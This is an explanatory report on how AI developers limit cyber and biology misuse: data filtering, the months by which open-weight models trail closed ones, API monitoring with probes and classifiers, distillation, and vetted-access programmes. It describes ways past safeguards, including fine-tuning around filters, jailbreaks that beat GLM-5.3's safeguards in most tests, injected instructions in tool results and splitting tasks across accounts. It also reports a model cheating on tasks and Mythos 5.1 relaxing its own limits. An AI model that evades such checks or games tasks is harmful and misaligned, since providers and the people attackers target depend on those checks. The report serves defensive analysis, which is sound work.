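Developers can filter dangerous material out of the training data so that a model never learns it. O'Brien and colleagues trained several models from scratch after removing documents related to dual-use biology. Their simplest filter dropped documents containing at least two terms from a list of warning words, which removed about 8% of the documents in the main training stage. In a milder version, used in the final training stage, a small AI classifier checked the flagged documents and kept the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

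The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training could withstand. This is a real obstacle for an attacker with little data or computing power.

Filtering protects less well against agents because the filtered models could still use dangerous knowledge they lacked when a prompt or search tool supplied it. An agent can therefore use a browser to get around the filter, and browsing was also one of the main sources of improvement in OpenAI's biology tests. O'Brien and colleagues found that circuit breaking, a defence that disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful material, helped against attacks that supply the missing information. But none of the defences they tested withstood an attack that combined supplying information with further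 training.

OpenAI's results with data filtering were less encouraging. It had filtered hazardous material from gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved the text from several biology datasets. To check the effect of the halving, the researchers compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, which had similar general ability but was trained without that cut. After they removed the refusals from both models, gpt-oss did about as well as o4-mini in biology. Half of a large collection may still contain most of the important facts, often more than once, so this result does not contradict the *Deep Ignorance* experiment, where the filter aimed to remove the whole topic.

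The *Deep Ignorance* models were also small, with 6.9 billion parameters, and O'Brien and colleagues did not train them to work as chatbots or agents. A larger model might reconstruct missing facts from general biology. Filtering would probably be even harder to apply to hacking, because an agent that breaks into computers relies mostly on ordinary knowledge of programming and networks, which a developer could not remove without ruining the model for legitimate users.

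## How far open-weight agents trail closed ones

The strongest models are usually released first through an API or to vetted users, so people who rely on downloaded weights have to wait for comparable models. Capability lag is the time between a closed model reaching a given level and an open-weight model matching it. If the lag is six months, anyone with enough hardware can run a model in June that is roughly as capable as the best closed models were the previous December, without a provider monitoring its use.

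### From scores to months

To calculate the lag, testers give an open model a set of tasks, find the first closed model that did at least as well, and subtract the release dates:

**lag = release date of the open model − release date of the first closed model with an equal or higher score**

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single index. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that Moonshot released on 20 April 2026, scores 151.6 on it. OpenAI's GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150.0, Google's Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) 153.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 (December 2025) 153.7. Gemini 3 Pro was the first of these three closed models to reach Kimi's score, so the lag is five months.

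The lag of any single model is only a rough figure. Kimi would have matched GPT-5, with a lag of more than eight months, if it had scored two points lower, and GPT-5.2, with a lag of just over four months, if it had scored two points higher. Epoch AI's margin of error for Kimi, from 148.4 to 159.3, is wider than that four-point range.

Evaluators also need a common scale when models have taken different tests. CAISI uses item response theory, a method from psychology for comparing students who answered questions of varying difficulty. It estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each task, so that

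**odds of success = 10^((ability − difficulty) ÷ 400)**

If one model solves a task half the time, a model 400 points stronger has ten times the odds of success, so it solves the task 91% of the time. CAISI then fits a straight line through the models that set a new record for their country, which smooths out the jumps between releases.

### One model, several lags

GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released on 16 June 2026, trailed closed models by two to seven months, depending on the test. One calculation in the table, from yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?*, uses the general index from Artificial Analysis, an independent tester.

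| Comparison | Closest closed model | Lag of GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai's own claim about coding | Slightly better than Claude Opus 4.7 (April 2026) | At most 2 months |
| General ability, yaroslavvb | GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 3.4 months |
| 70 narrow hacking tasks, AISI | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| Hacking benchmarks, CAISI | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| General ability, CAISI | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 6 months |
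| Simulated network attack, AISI | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Just under 7 months |

AISI summarised its July 2026 study as finding that open models trail closed ones by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. The two ends of the newer range come from two kinds of test, so the range isn't a margin of error.

Each of the 70 narrow tasks tests a particular skill, such as exploiting a website or breaking a cipher. Eighteen suit someone with a technical background but little security experience, and eight usually require more than ten years in the field. Each model had five attempts per task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 at all four levels of difficulty, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which is five months older.

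The longer test was The Last Ones, a cyber range with about 20 machines and a 32-step attack that AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs of up to 100 million tokens each, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, which left it level with the older Opus 4.5. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not among the leading models at hacking even when it was released. DeepSeek's lag on this test was therefore longer than the headline range.

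Public benchmarks tend to make open models look closer to closed ones than private benchmarks do. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks from spring 2026, found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 fit this pattern. On SWE-bench Verified, a public set of programming problems, GLM-5.2 scored 75% and GPT-5.5 scored 81%. On PortBench, a private test of translating programs into other languages, they scored 42% and 78%. The gap on the public test may be smaller partly because scores there are bunched near the top.

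Estimates across many models are steadier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts open-weight models' average lag in general capabilities at three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026.

There's little reason to think open models are consistently further behind in hacking than in other work. Based on GLM-5.3, Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the lag in hacking was 6 to 7 months, which looks longer than the general lag. CAISI found the reverse for GLM-5.2, which was four months behind in hacking and six overall. These figures also come from different models, tasks and methods.

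### Kimi K3 and its successor

UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, jointly tested Kimi K3 in July 2026, before Moonshot published the weights. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) puts it ahead of GLM-5.2 but well behind the best American models. The exploit tasks came from ExploitBench, which gives a model 41 known flaws in Chrome's V8 engine and awards credit for each stage of an attack.

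| Result | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|
| Average step reached in The Last Ones | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Runs that completed the whole attack | 1 of 10 | 6 and 7 of 10 for the two best |
| Exploits with arbitrary code execution | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |

Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten runs, which shows that it can attack a small, weakly defended network by itself once somebody gives it initial access. Ten runs are too few to estimate its success rate precisely, and the true rate could be below 1% or as high as 45%.

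Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, and *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) gives the leaders' average as 76%. Kimi K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution, the most serious outcome of an exploit, which lets the attacker run any command on the target. All its credit came from lesser stages, such as crashing the program. The leaders often finished an exploit, so a lag based on those percentages would miss this difference.

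Moonshot released a stronger version, Kimi K3.1 Pro, through an API in October and released its weights in November. On 8 December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that Kimi matched Mythos 5, a closed model from June, on three new cyber ranges with stronger security. The lag is therefore about four months if measured to the API release and five if measured to the release of the weights.

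On one of these ranges, a small company network called Doing Life, Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and Mythos 5 in 2 of 10, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5* (2026). The machines had current patches and real-time antivirus. Neither model finished Zero Energy, the hardest range, but OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has since done so.

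In July the institutes judged Kimi K3 "significantly below" the best models of the day, while in December AISI judged its successor "comparable" to a model that was already several months old. These findings can be reconciled because, when closed models improve quickly, a model four months behind can be far weaker than the current best.

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new version as Kimi K3 with much more training. Anyone with the older weights and enough computing power could in principle have made similar gains, so July's test may have understated what those weights could do after further training. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot also deliberately reduced the new model's ability to write exploits before releasing it. Users may be able to restore some of that ability through training.

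### Long attacks and single skills

A longer lag on long attacks suggests that open models are further behind at something only long tasks demand, such as keeping track of what has already failed. Small differences in reliability at each step compound over a long attack, but that alone would not lengthen the lag. If an open model were as reliable at each step as a closed model from four months earlier, the two would also do equally well over 32 steps, and the lag would be four months on both kinds of test.

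In AISI's July study, both open models trailed closed ones by more on the range than on narrow tasks. GLM-5.2 was four months behind on narrow tasks and almost seven on the range. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind on narrow tasks and more than seven on the range.

Irregular found a similar pattern in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. Kimi K3 did well on self-contained tasks such as forging certificates and exploiting browsers. It also solved at least one multi-stage scenario in CyScenarioBench, which no open-weight model had done before, but it solved none of the open-ended research tasks on real software. Irregular concluded that the leading closed models are ahead mostly because they are more reliable over long periods, rather than because they know more about security.

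GLM-5.3 later completed 3 of 13 CyScenarioBench scenarios at least once. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that Irregular had seen closed models begin the same progression with GPT-5.2, from December 2025. Kimi K3 came out seven months after GPT-5.2.

The evidence from mid-2026 that open-weight agents trail closed ones by longer on multi-step work than on narrow tasks is fairly good, but that difference may already be narrowing. In the newest result, Kimi K3.1 Pro was only four or five months behind on AISI's new ranges, about the same lag as GLM-5.2 had on narrow tasks. Moonshot's extra training may have targeted long tasks, or these particular ranges may have suited the model.

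### What the tests leave out

AISI treats its cyber range results as weaker evidence than its narrow task results because it has far fewer ranges. It also can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or because it lost track of the plan. The Last Ones, one of the ranges, has a route through the network built in on purpose, no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. A clumsy agent that makes hundreds of noisy attempts can do as well there as a careful one, but it would do much worse on a monitored network. If open models are clumsier than closed ones, these tests understate their lag.

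Other choices make the lag look too long. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, and thinks it slightly underestimated their abilities. The joint assessment of Kimi K3's overall hacking ability uses only ExploitBench, whereas the other models' scores use several benchmarks.

Memorised code can also distort the comparison. Irregular asked GLM-5.3 to find flaws planted in open-source code, and in about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, the model drew on code it had memorised. Closed models do this as well, so it's unclear which side it favours, but a score partly based on recall is a weaker guide to how a model would do on a company's private software. The lag also depends on the task. In Z.ai's own tests, which Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports, GLM-5.3 beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at finding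 known flaws but trailed both at exploiting them, so the formula would give no lag on the first test and a clear lag on the second.

Token caps could bias the measured lag in either direction. A model that writes a lot before acting reaches the cap sooner, even if its tokens are cheap. A low cap also holds back a model that makes good use of long attempts. In a Lyptus Research study described in The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, raising the cap from 2 million to 10 million tokens increased the length of tasks GPT-5.3 Codex could complete from about 3 hours to about 10. If leading closed models gain more than open ones from larger budgets, low caps make the lag look smaller than it is.

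AISI checked for this by repeating its narrow tests with 50 million tokens and a larger set of 96 tasks, and each open model still matched the same closed model. On some of its tests, CAISI counts output tokens in full, new input at 23% and all input at 2%, so that an agent on a long run doesn't use up its budget by rereading its own record.

### A cheaper model can try more often

Even a fair cap on tokens doesn't account for their price. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI's figures were $15.17 per task for Opus 4.6 and $6.12 for GLM-5.2. The gap between Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro was much larger, at $12.50 and $0.28, so an attacker could run DeepSeek about 45 times for the price of one Opus 4.5 attempt. These figures use developers' advertised prices, but AISI ran the open models through other hosts, so actual costs may vary.

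A weaker model can make up for a lag with extra attempts if it has some chance of success and the target allows retries. If Kimi K3 really completes The Last Ones 10% of the time, 12 independent attempts would give it about a 72% chance of at least one success, as good as a single attempt by the best closed model. Those 12 attempts would cost less in total if each cost less than a twelfth of the closed model's run. The $85 that AISI paid for one range run with Opus 4.5 would buy 71 runs with DeepSeek, but they would help little if they all stalled at the same step.

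That limit has become less important. In CyberScoop's *AI’s ‘middle class’ has gotten dramatically better at hacking*, Albert Ziegler of the security company XBOW says he gave cheaper models more time and saw them overtake the leading ones. Six months earlier, he says, an open model would get lost on a long task.

A small criminal group could afford such attacks at the latest prices. Faisal (2026) reports in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* that Kimi K3.1 Pro's successful runs on the new ranges cost about $42 each. If failed runs cost the same, an attacker who succeeds 30% of the time would spend $140 per success on average.

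### What a lag in months hides

The same lag can represent a small or a large difference in ability, depending on the pace of progress. If the length of task that models can complete doubles at a steady rate,

**open model's task length ÷ closed model's task length = 2^(−lag ÷ doubling time)**

Lyptus Research estimated that open models trail closed ones by 5.7 months and that the length of hacking tasks models can handle has recently doubled every 5.7 months. At that pace, open models could handle tasks half as long as closed ones could. At the slower pace it measured for the whole period since 2019, a doubling every 9.8 months, the same lag would have left open models handling tasks about two-thirds as long. The gap in task length can therefore widen even if the lag stays the same, and defenders who use the lag as preparation time may have more to prepare for.

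The comparisons also measure what closed models can do rather than what most people can get from them. CAISI and AISI disabled the closed models' external filters for their capability tests, but ordinary customers face those filters, which stopped Claude Fable 5 in every run of Kassianik and colleagues' experiments. If a closed model refuses a criminal's request and an open one accepts it, the open model is already the best one available for that crime, and its lag in capability gives no protection.

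In *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get around GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. None of these techniques worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic sells Claude, so an independent replication would be valuable, but Kimi K3.1 Pro also refused none of the tasks in AISI's tests.

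These estimates exclude models that companies have not released. Tech Jack Solutions, summarising Epoch AI's work, gives this as a reason the true general lag may exceed four months. The omission matters less for outsiders' uplift than for comparisons of what companies or countries can build, because outsiders can't use unreleased models.

What a downloadable model can already do matters more to network defenders than how far it trails the best closed one. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each, after the fixes became public but before users had received them. An attacker doing the same could use any model that produces a working exploit before the update arrives, even if it isn't the best available.

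## API access: what a provider can see, refuse and withdraw

Under API access, the provider can inspect an agent's traffic at every step, refuse some requests and cut off a user. The protection this gives depends on what the traffic reveals about the user's purpose and how quickly the provider acts.

### The path of one session

A contractor hired to test a hospital's security might ask an agent to look for weak points in the hospital's network, and a thief could type the same request.

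The provider first checks the account, which is usually linked to a payment method and an internet address. These checks identify who is sending the traffic, but sometimes they identify the wrong person. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who stole an API key, the code that identifies a paying customer's software, and used it for about three weeks. An account check alone would have attributed their requests to the customer.

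Each API request from an agent includes the record of the session so far. By step 40, the provider may hold the user's original request, 39 actions and their results, unless the user's software has shortened the record to save tokens.

Next, the model may decline, because it was trained to refuse some requests. Other checks run outside the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes two for Claude Fable 5.1, the public version of a model that vetted users can use with fewer safeguards under the name Mythos 5.1. A probe uses the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text to pick out traffic related to cybersecurity. A separate language model, trained as a classifier, then examines only that traffic, and Anthropic uses both results to decide whether to block the exchange. On most interfaces, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers a blocked request instead, so the contractor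 may get weaker help rather than none.

If nothing blocks the request, the model's output may be a tool call, such as an instruction to run a command or open a file. Claude Code's default mode has a classifier that can stop a dangerous call before it runs, and probes that inspect the call's result before the model acts on it. Anthropic built these checks mainly to protect users from outsiders who hide instructions in web pages or emails.

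The provider also keeps logs. According to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*, Anthropic retains all traffic to these models for 30 days. Reviewers and automated tools can then look for patterns that no single request shows. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) found this kind of monitoring promising, but it requires a stable account identity that links a user's sessions. If the evidence is strong enough, the provider bans the account, which stops further requests but leaves the user with everything the model has already produced.

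### Where the tools run

An agent's tools can run on the provider's servers or on the user's machine. The provider sees the model's inputs and outputs in both cases, but it sees what the tool does only when the tool runs on its servers.

| | Tool on the provider's servers | Tool on the user's machine |
|---|---|---|
| Typical examples | Web search, a temporary computer for running code | A terminal, local files, a company's own software |
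| The model's tool call | Visible | Visible |
| What the tool does | Visible to the extent that the provider records it | Hidden, apart from what the user's software reports |
| The result | The provider has the original | The provider has whatever the user's software sends back |
| Ways to stop it | Refuse the call, end the program or cut its network connection | Refuse the call or later requests, but not end a program already running |

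If the contractor's agent scans the hospital from the provider's servers, the provider can record every address the agent contacts. If the scan runs on the contractor's laptop, the provider sees only the command and the output sent back to the model, and one command can start a program that runs for hours without contacting the model again. An attack on a private network will usually need tools on a machine the user controls, which limits the provider's view of the activity it most wants to monitor.

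Claude Code falls between the two. Its commands often run on the user's machine, but Anthropic writes the software and can build checks into it. An API customer who writes a scaffold from scratch can omit those checks, but the probe and classifier on Anthropic's servers still apply.

### More evidence, and more ordinary-looking steps

An agent session tends to reveal more to the provider than a chat. A chat user can ask about a type of server without saying who owns it, while an agent's tool results may contain the name of the hospital that owns the server, its staff list and patient files. A long session also gives the provider more chances to notice a problem. If a check catches only 5% of harmful steps, and each step is independent, it would catch 92% of sessions with 50 harmful steps. False alarms accumulate too. A check that wrongly stops 0.1% of harmless steps would interrupt about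 5% of harmless 50-step sessions. Real steps are not independent, though. A session that looks legitimate at the start may keep looking legitimate, so the true detection rate could be much lower.

Most individual actions in an attack are things administrators do all day, such as listing files, reading settings and testing logins. The contractor and the thief may issue identical commands, and the main difference between them is the hospital's permission, which the provider usually cannot verify. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5 did. In long test conversations, Anthropic's reviewers also saw the model help before it had established the user's purpose, and sometimes relax a limit it had set earlier. A user can also spread a task over several accounts or models, so that no single provider sees all of it.

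Harmful content in tool results can also lead a provider to suspect the wrong person. The security company Gray Swan tested Fable 5.1 on tasks in which an outsider had planted a harmful instruction in material the agent would read. In about half of the coding runs, Anthropic's classifiers switched the session to Opus 4.8. The simulated user had done nothing wrong, so a provider that treated every triggered classifier as evidence against the account holder would punish the victims of such attacks.

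Anthropic decides some of these cases with a rule about the activity rather than a guess about the user. Fable 5.1 may search source code for flaws, but its safeguards block it from doing the same with compiled programs, the machine-readable form in which companies usually sell software. Defenders are more likely than attackers to have the source code. The rule still lets attackers study open-source software, and it blocks defenders who need to examine a program they bought.

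### How well the safeguards work

Many older misuse tests are poor measures of safeguards because models seldom refuse their questions. Brown and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet answered more than 99.9% of the questions in one leading set. A useful test needs requests that a model should refuse and similar ones that it should accept.

Anthropic's test of Claude Code contains 61 malicious requests, such as writing malware, and 61 permitted ones, such as checking a website for flaws. Anthropic ran each request ten times. A separate test has 112 malicious tasks for an agent that operates a computer. Both tests leave out the external classifiers, so they mainly measure refusals the model learned in training.

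| Model | Malicious coding requests refused | Permitted coding requests completed | Malicious computer tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 | 90.3% | 98.4% | 85.7% |
| Opus 5 | 83.6% | 99.7% | 93.8% |
| Sonnet 5 | 90.7% | 96.9% | 84.7% |
| Mythos 5 | 90.7% | 99.0% | 85.7% |

Mythos 5.1 did not refuse about 59 of the 610 malicious coding runs. Opus 5 had the lowest refusal rate on malicious coding requests and the highest on malicious computer tasks, so a model's refusal rate with one set of tools is a poor predictor of its rate with another.

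The external classifiers make a large difference in cybersecurity. Anthropic reports that they fired consistently across its hacking evaluations, which left Fable 5.1 performing almost exactly like Opus 4.8. By that measure, Fable 5.1 gives hackers no uplift over a model they could already use. They could still get some uplift from it, because Opus 4.8 itself has hacking skills.

Outside testers had little success against the full system. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests trying to reproduce exploits for known flaws, and never got a complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. Four sessions did produce a working exploit, but a weaker model supplied the critical steps. 10a Labs sent more than 6,700 prompts and obtained nothing it considered usable as a weapon. These are good results, but Anthropic hired the testers, and a patient criminal group could spend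 much more than 74 hours.

Safeguards can also block legitimate users. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June, it said that the model's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average and sometimes caught harmless requests. Fable 5.1 blocks less defensive work than Fable 5 did, but more than Opus 5 does.

False alarms are hard to avoid when misuse is rare. If b is the share of sessions that are malicious, s the share of those that a classifier flags, and f the share of harmless sessions it flags by mistake, then

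**share of flagged sessions that are malicious = b × s ÷ [b × s + (1 − b) × f]**

Suppose one session in 10,000 is malicious, and the classifier flags 99% of malicious sessions and 1% of harmless ones. In a million sessions, it would flag 99 malicious and 9,999 harmless sessions, so only about 1% of the flags would be correct. This is a good reason to pass flagged requests to a weaker model and reserve bans for cases with more evidence.

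Collecting that evidence takes time. The thieves with the stolen API key had about three weeks, although Anthropic may have noticed them sooner. Another intrusion in the same threat report went from one stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. Only a check during the session could have helped that victim, although a ban days later can still protect others.

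The threat report selects the most notable cases that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Apart from one case of copying, none involved Anthropic's Fable or Mythos-class models. The reason may be that stronger safeguards deterred or stopped attackers, that attackers preferred cheaper models, or that some misuse went unnoticed or was left out of the selection.

### Withdrawing a model

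A provider can withdraw a whole model as well as an account. *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, an archive page by the software vendor Bike4Mind, records that access to both models stopped on 12 June 2026, three days after launch, following a US government export-control directive.

But even after a complete shutdown, customers keep the text they have received, and a competitor can use that text to train another model. This technique, called distillation, is common and often legitimate, since AI companies use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models.

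The competitor sends many prompts to the stronger model, called the teacher, and stores the answers. It then trains its own model, the student, to make those answers more probable. For an answer of T tokens, the training reduces

**loss = −(1/T) × Σ log P(tokenₜ | prompt, earlier tokens)**

where P is the probability that the student assigns to each token the teacher wrote, and the sum runs over the whole answer. The method needs only text, so a competitor can do it through an API without ever holding the teacher's weights. If it then publishes the student, anyone can download some of the closed model's skill. The student may pick up a few refusals from the answers, but the probe and the classifier stay on the teacher's servers.

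### The allegations of 2026

In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy from Claude. It attributed more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The main targets were reasoning, coding and tool use. Anthropic said DeepSeek had also used Claude to grade answers, which gave it a reward signal for training its own model.

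A larger accusation followed in June. Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* reports a letter to two US senators in which Anthropic alleged 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. That comes to about 26 exchanges per account per day, which a programmer with a coding agent could easily exceed, so any one of these accounts would look normal by itself.

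Anthropic looks for signs of coordination between accounts, such as shared payment methods, synchronised timing and thousands of near-identical prompts. Bans have a limited effect because resellers replace each closed account with a new one. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. Anthropic says it caught MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

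Anthropic says it identified the companies with high confidence, partly by matching request data to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Outsiders can't check that data. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accuses and uses the allegations to argue for export controls on chips. According to TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*, none of the three had responded by publication. Alibaba did not immediately respond to the June accusation either.

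The White House had already accused China in April, Euronext notes. On 22 July, White House technology official Michael Kratsios wrote that Moonshot had distilled Fable to develop the newly released Kimi K3, according to The Standard's *US accuses China's Moonshot of stealing from Anthropic's Fable*. CyberScoop pointed out that Kratsios did not explain how the government knew. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he was considering sanctions. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) describes the position as an attempt to act against covert copying without restricting open-weight models in general.

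Moonshot had already denied the rumour. Its head of enterprise business, Huang Zhenxin, credited K3's gains to original architectural changes, the Chinese journalist 李 (2026) reports in *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议*. The same article reports that OpenAI's Dean Ball, a critic of K3, accepted that distillation could not account for its performance. Researchers quoted by Shen (2026) in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* also pointed to the lack of evidence. In a statement translated by CSET, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, China's Commerce Ministry called the accusation a double standard and said that many US companies had distilled Chinese models.

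华尔街见闻's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼* reports a more specific objection from Randy Xia, a Moonshot employee. Xia argues that Fable came out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, which would have left 15 days to research, distil, train and release a frontier model. This is a strong argument against the claim that Moonshot built K3 from Fable's answers, but a weaker one against the claim that Moonshot added some of those answers late in K3's training. Fable had also been available for three days in June before its suspension. The public evidence does not prove the accusation.

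### Could distillation explain Kimi K3's weak exploits?

K3 did well on general benchmarks but never completed an exploit in joint tests by the UK AISI and the US CAISI. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that K3 may have seen few advanced exploits in training. If Moonshot trained it largely on Claude's answers, the data would have contained plenty of programming and agent work but few such exploits, because Anthropic's classifiers block them. Safeguards of this kind did not hold back the US models in the tests, because the evaluators had switched off those models' system-level safeguards.

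The explanation is plausible, but the test results don't establish it. GLM-5.2 also failed to complete any exploit, so K3's failure may only reflect how hard the task is for models some months behind the leaders. A better test would compare K3's results on topics that Claude's classifiers block with those on equally difficult topics that they allow. If the explanation is right, K3 should be further behind the leaders on the blocked topics, whereas a general lag would affect both.

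If the hypothesis is right, classifiers protect against misuse in individual sessions and also keep some dangerous skills out of copied models. They would do much less to stop people copying general agent skills, such as planning, using tools and recovering from errors, because those skills appear in millions of harmless coding sessions. These are also the skills that open-weight models have most lacked in long attacks.

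## Restricted access: vetted users and internal-only models

A provider that sees only an agent's traffic cannot reliably tell a hospital's contractor from a thief who types the same commands. Under restricted access, the provider first checks the person or organisation, then loosens the safeguards for the kind of work it has approved.

### From one model to a vetting programme

Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. In April 2026 it offered the model to selected defenders through a programme called Project Glasswing, rather than putting it on general sale. The launch partners named in Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* include Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic charged $25 per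 million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, and promised up to $100 million in credits.

In June, Anthropic began offering this class of model to everyone as Fable and to vetted users as Mythos. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as the same model with different safeguards. If a Fable 5.1 user asks for an exploit or a penetration test, Anthropic redirects the request to its Opus models.

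Because Fable and Mythos are the same model, the gap between their scores shows how much the safeguards reduce performance. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports 74.6% for Fable 5.2 and 75.3% for Mythos 5.2 on a test of scientific research. Ordinary customers therefore lose little on most work. They lose much more on hacking, where Fable 5.1 did about as well as the older Opus 4.8.

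Alongside Glasswing, Anthropic was already giving vetted security professionals some Opus and Sonnet models with fewer blocks through its Cyber Verification Program. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes how the company added Mythos 5.1 to this programme in October and split it into three tiers, each of which also includes Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5. The public can use Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 too, but with classifiers that stop most security work. On CyScenarioBench, which tests multi-stage hacking scenarios, Opus 5.5 without safeguards scored 67.6% and Mythos 5.1 scored 61.7%. Permission to get past the classifiers may now matter more to a hacker than the choice of model.

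### What Anthropic checks and records

The tiers differ in the work they allow and the evidence they require, as Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Responding to break-ins, analysing malware, confirming that flaws are real | Authorised penetration tests, writing exploits and attack tools | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers |
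| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target time for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None, because Anthropic reviews each case in depth with the US government |

An individual shows a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number. For Red Team Access, a testing firm also needs evidence such as a professional accreditation or recent credit for finding a flaw listed in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. A company's own red team, the staff who attack its systems to test them, must confirm that somebody with authority over the system being tested approves each test in advance.

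Applicants also attest to their own security. Defense Access requires multi-factor authentication. It allows only API keys that expire within seven days, and after 15 December 2026 it allows none. The higher tiers add background checks, company-controlled devices and limits on outgoing network traffic. These measures make stolen access harder to use if the customer has actually put them in place.

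Some safeguards remain after approval, including those for biology. All tiers prohibit extortion, mass destruction of data, denial-of-service attacks and any request with a stated malicious purpose. A security firm needs separate approval to use its access for clients. In a managed service, the client does not prompt the model but receives finished work that the firm's staff have reviewed.

The 30-day retention of traffic also applies to vetted users, although some customers are exempt, and Anthropic stores none of their data. Under a newer system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the records stay in the customer's own cloud storage, and by default the customer does any human review. This protects confidential code, but it means a customer would be reviewing itself if its own managers were misusing the model.

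Anthropic knows from vetting who the contractor is, but it cannot confirm from the traffic that the hospital agreed to this particular test. It therefore relies on the firm's word and on what reviewers notice later.

### OpenAI's programmes and access for biologists

OpenAI also has a trusted-access programme for security work, and Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes the two companies as converging on selective access. OpenAI has a model called GPT-6 Cyber, while Anthropic sells one model at two levels of safeguards. Anthropic's comparison table gives GPT-6 Cyber 61% on CyScenarioBench and Mythos 5.2 76.3%, but the two scores come from different tasks, so they can't be used to rank the models.

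Access for biologists is narrower. Through its *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, OpenAI offers a less restricted version of its services to selected institutions that already have service agreements with it. OpenAI considers their biosafety and security controls, among other things, before admitting them.

Anthropic's equivalent is the Life Sciences Verification Program, which it developed with the US government. In August, Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* said biologists and chemists would still be limited to Opus models for now, because Fable blocks professional biology and drug development. By then, Anthropic had enrolled its first life-science participants for Mythos, and researchers can now apply.

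The case for giving vetted users early access is also weaker in biology, because nobody can protect people from a new pathogen the way a software company can fix a flaw, by sending an update to millions of machines.

### The value of a head start

Anthropic presents Glasswing as a way to give defenders time before similar models reach attackers. The value of that time depends on how quickly they can use it:

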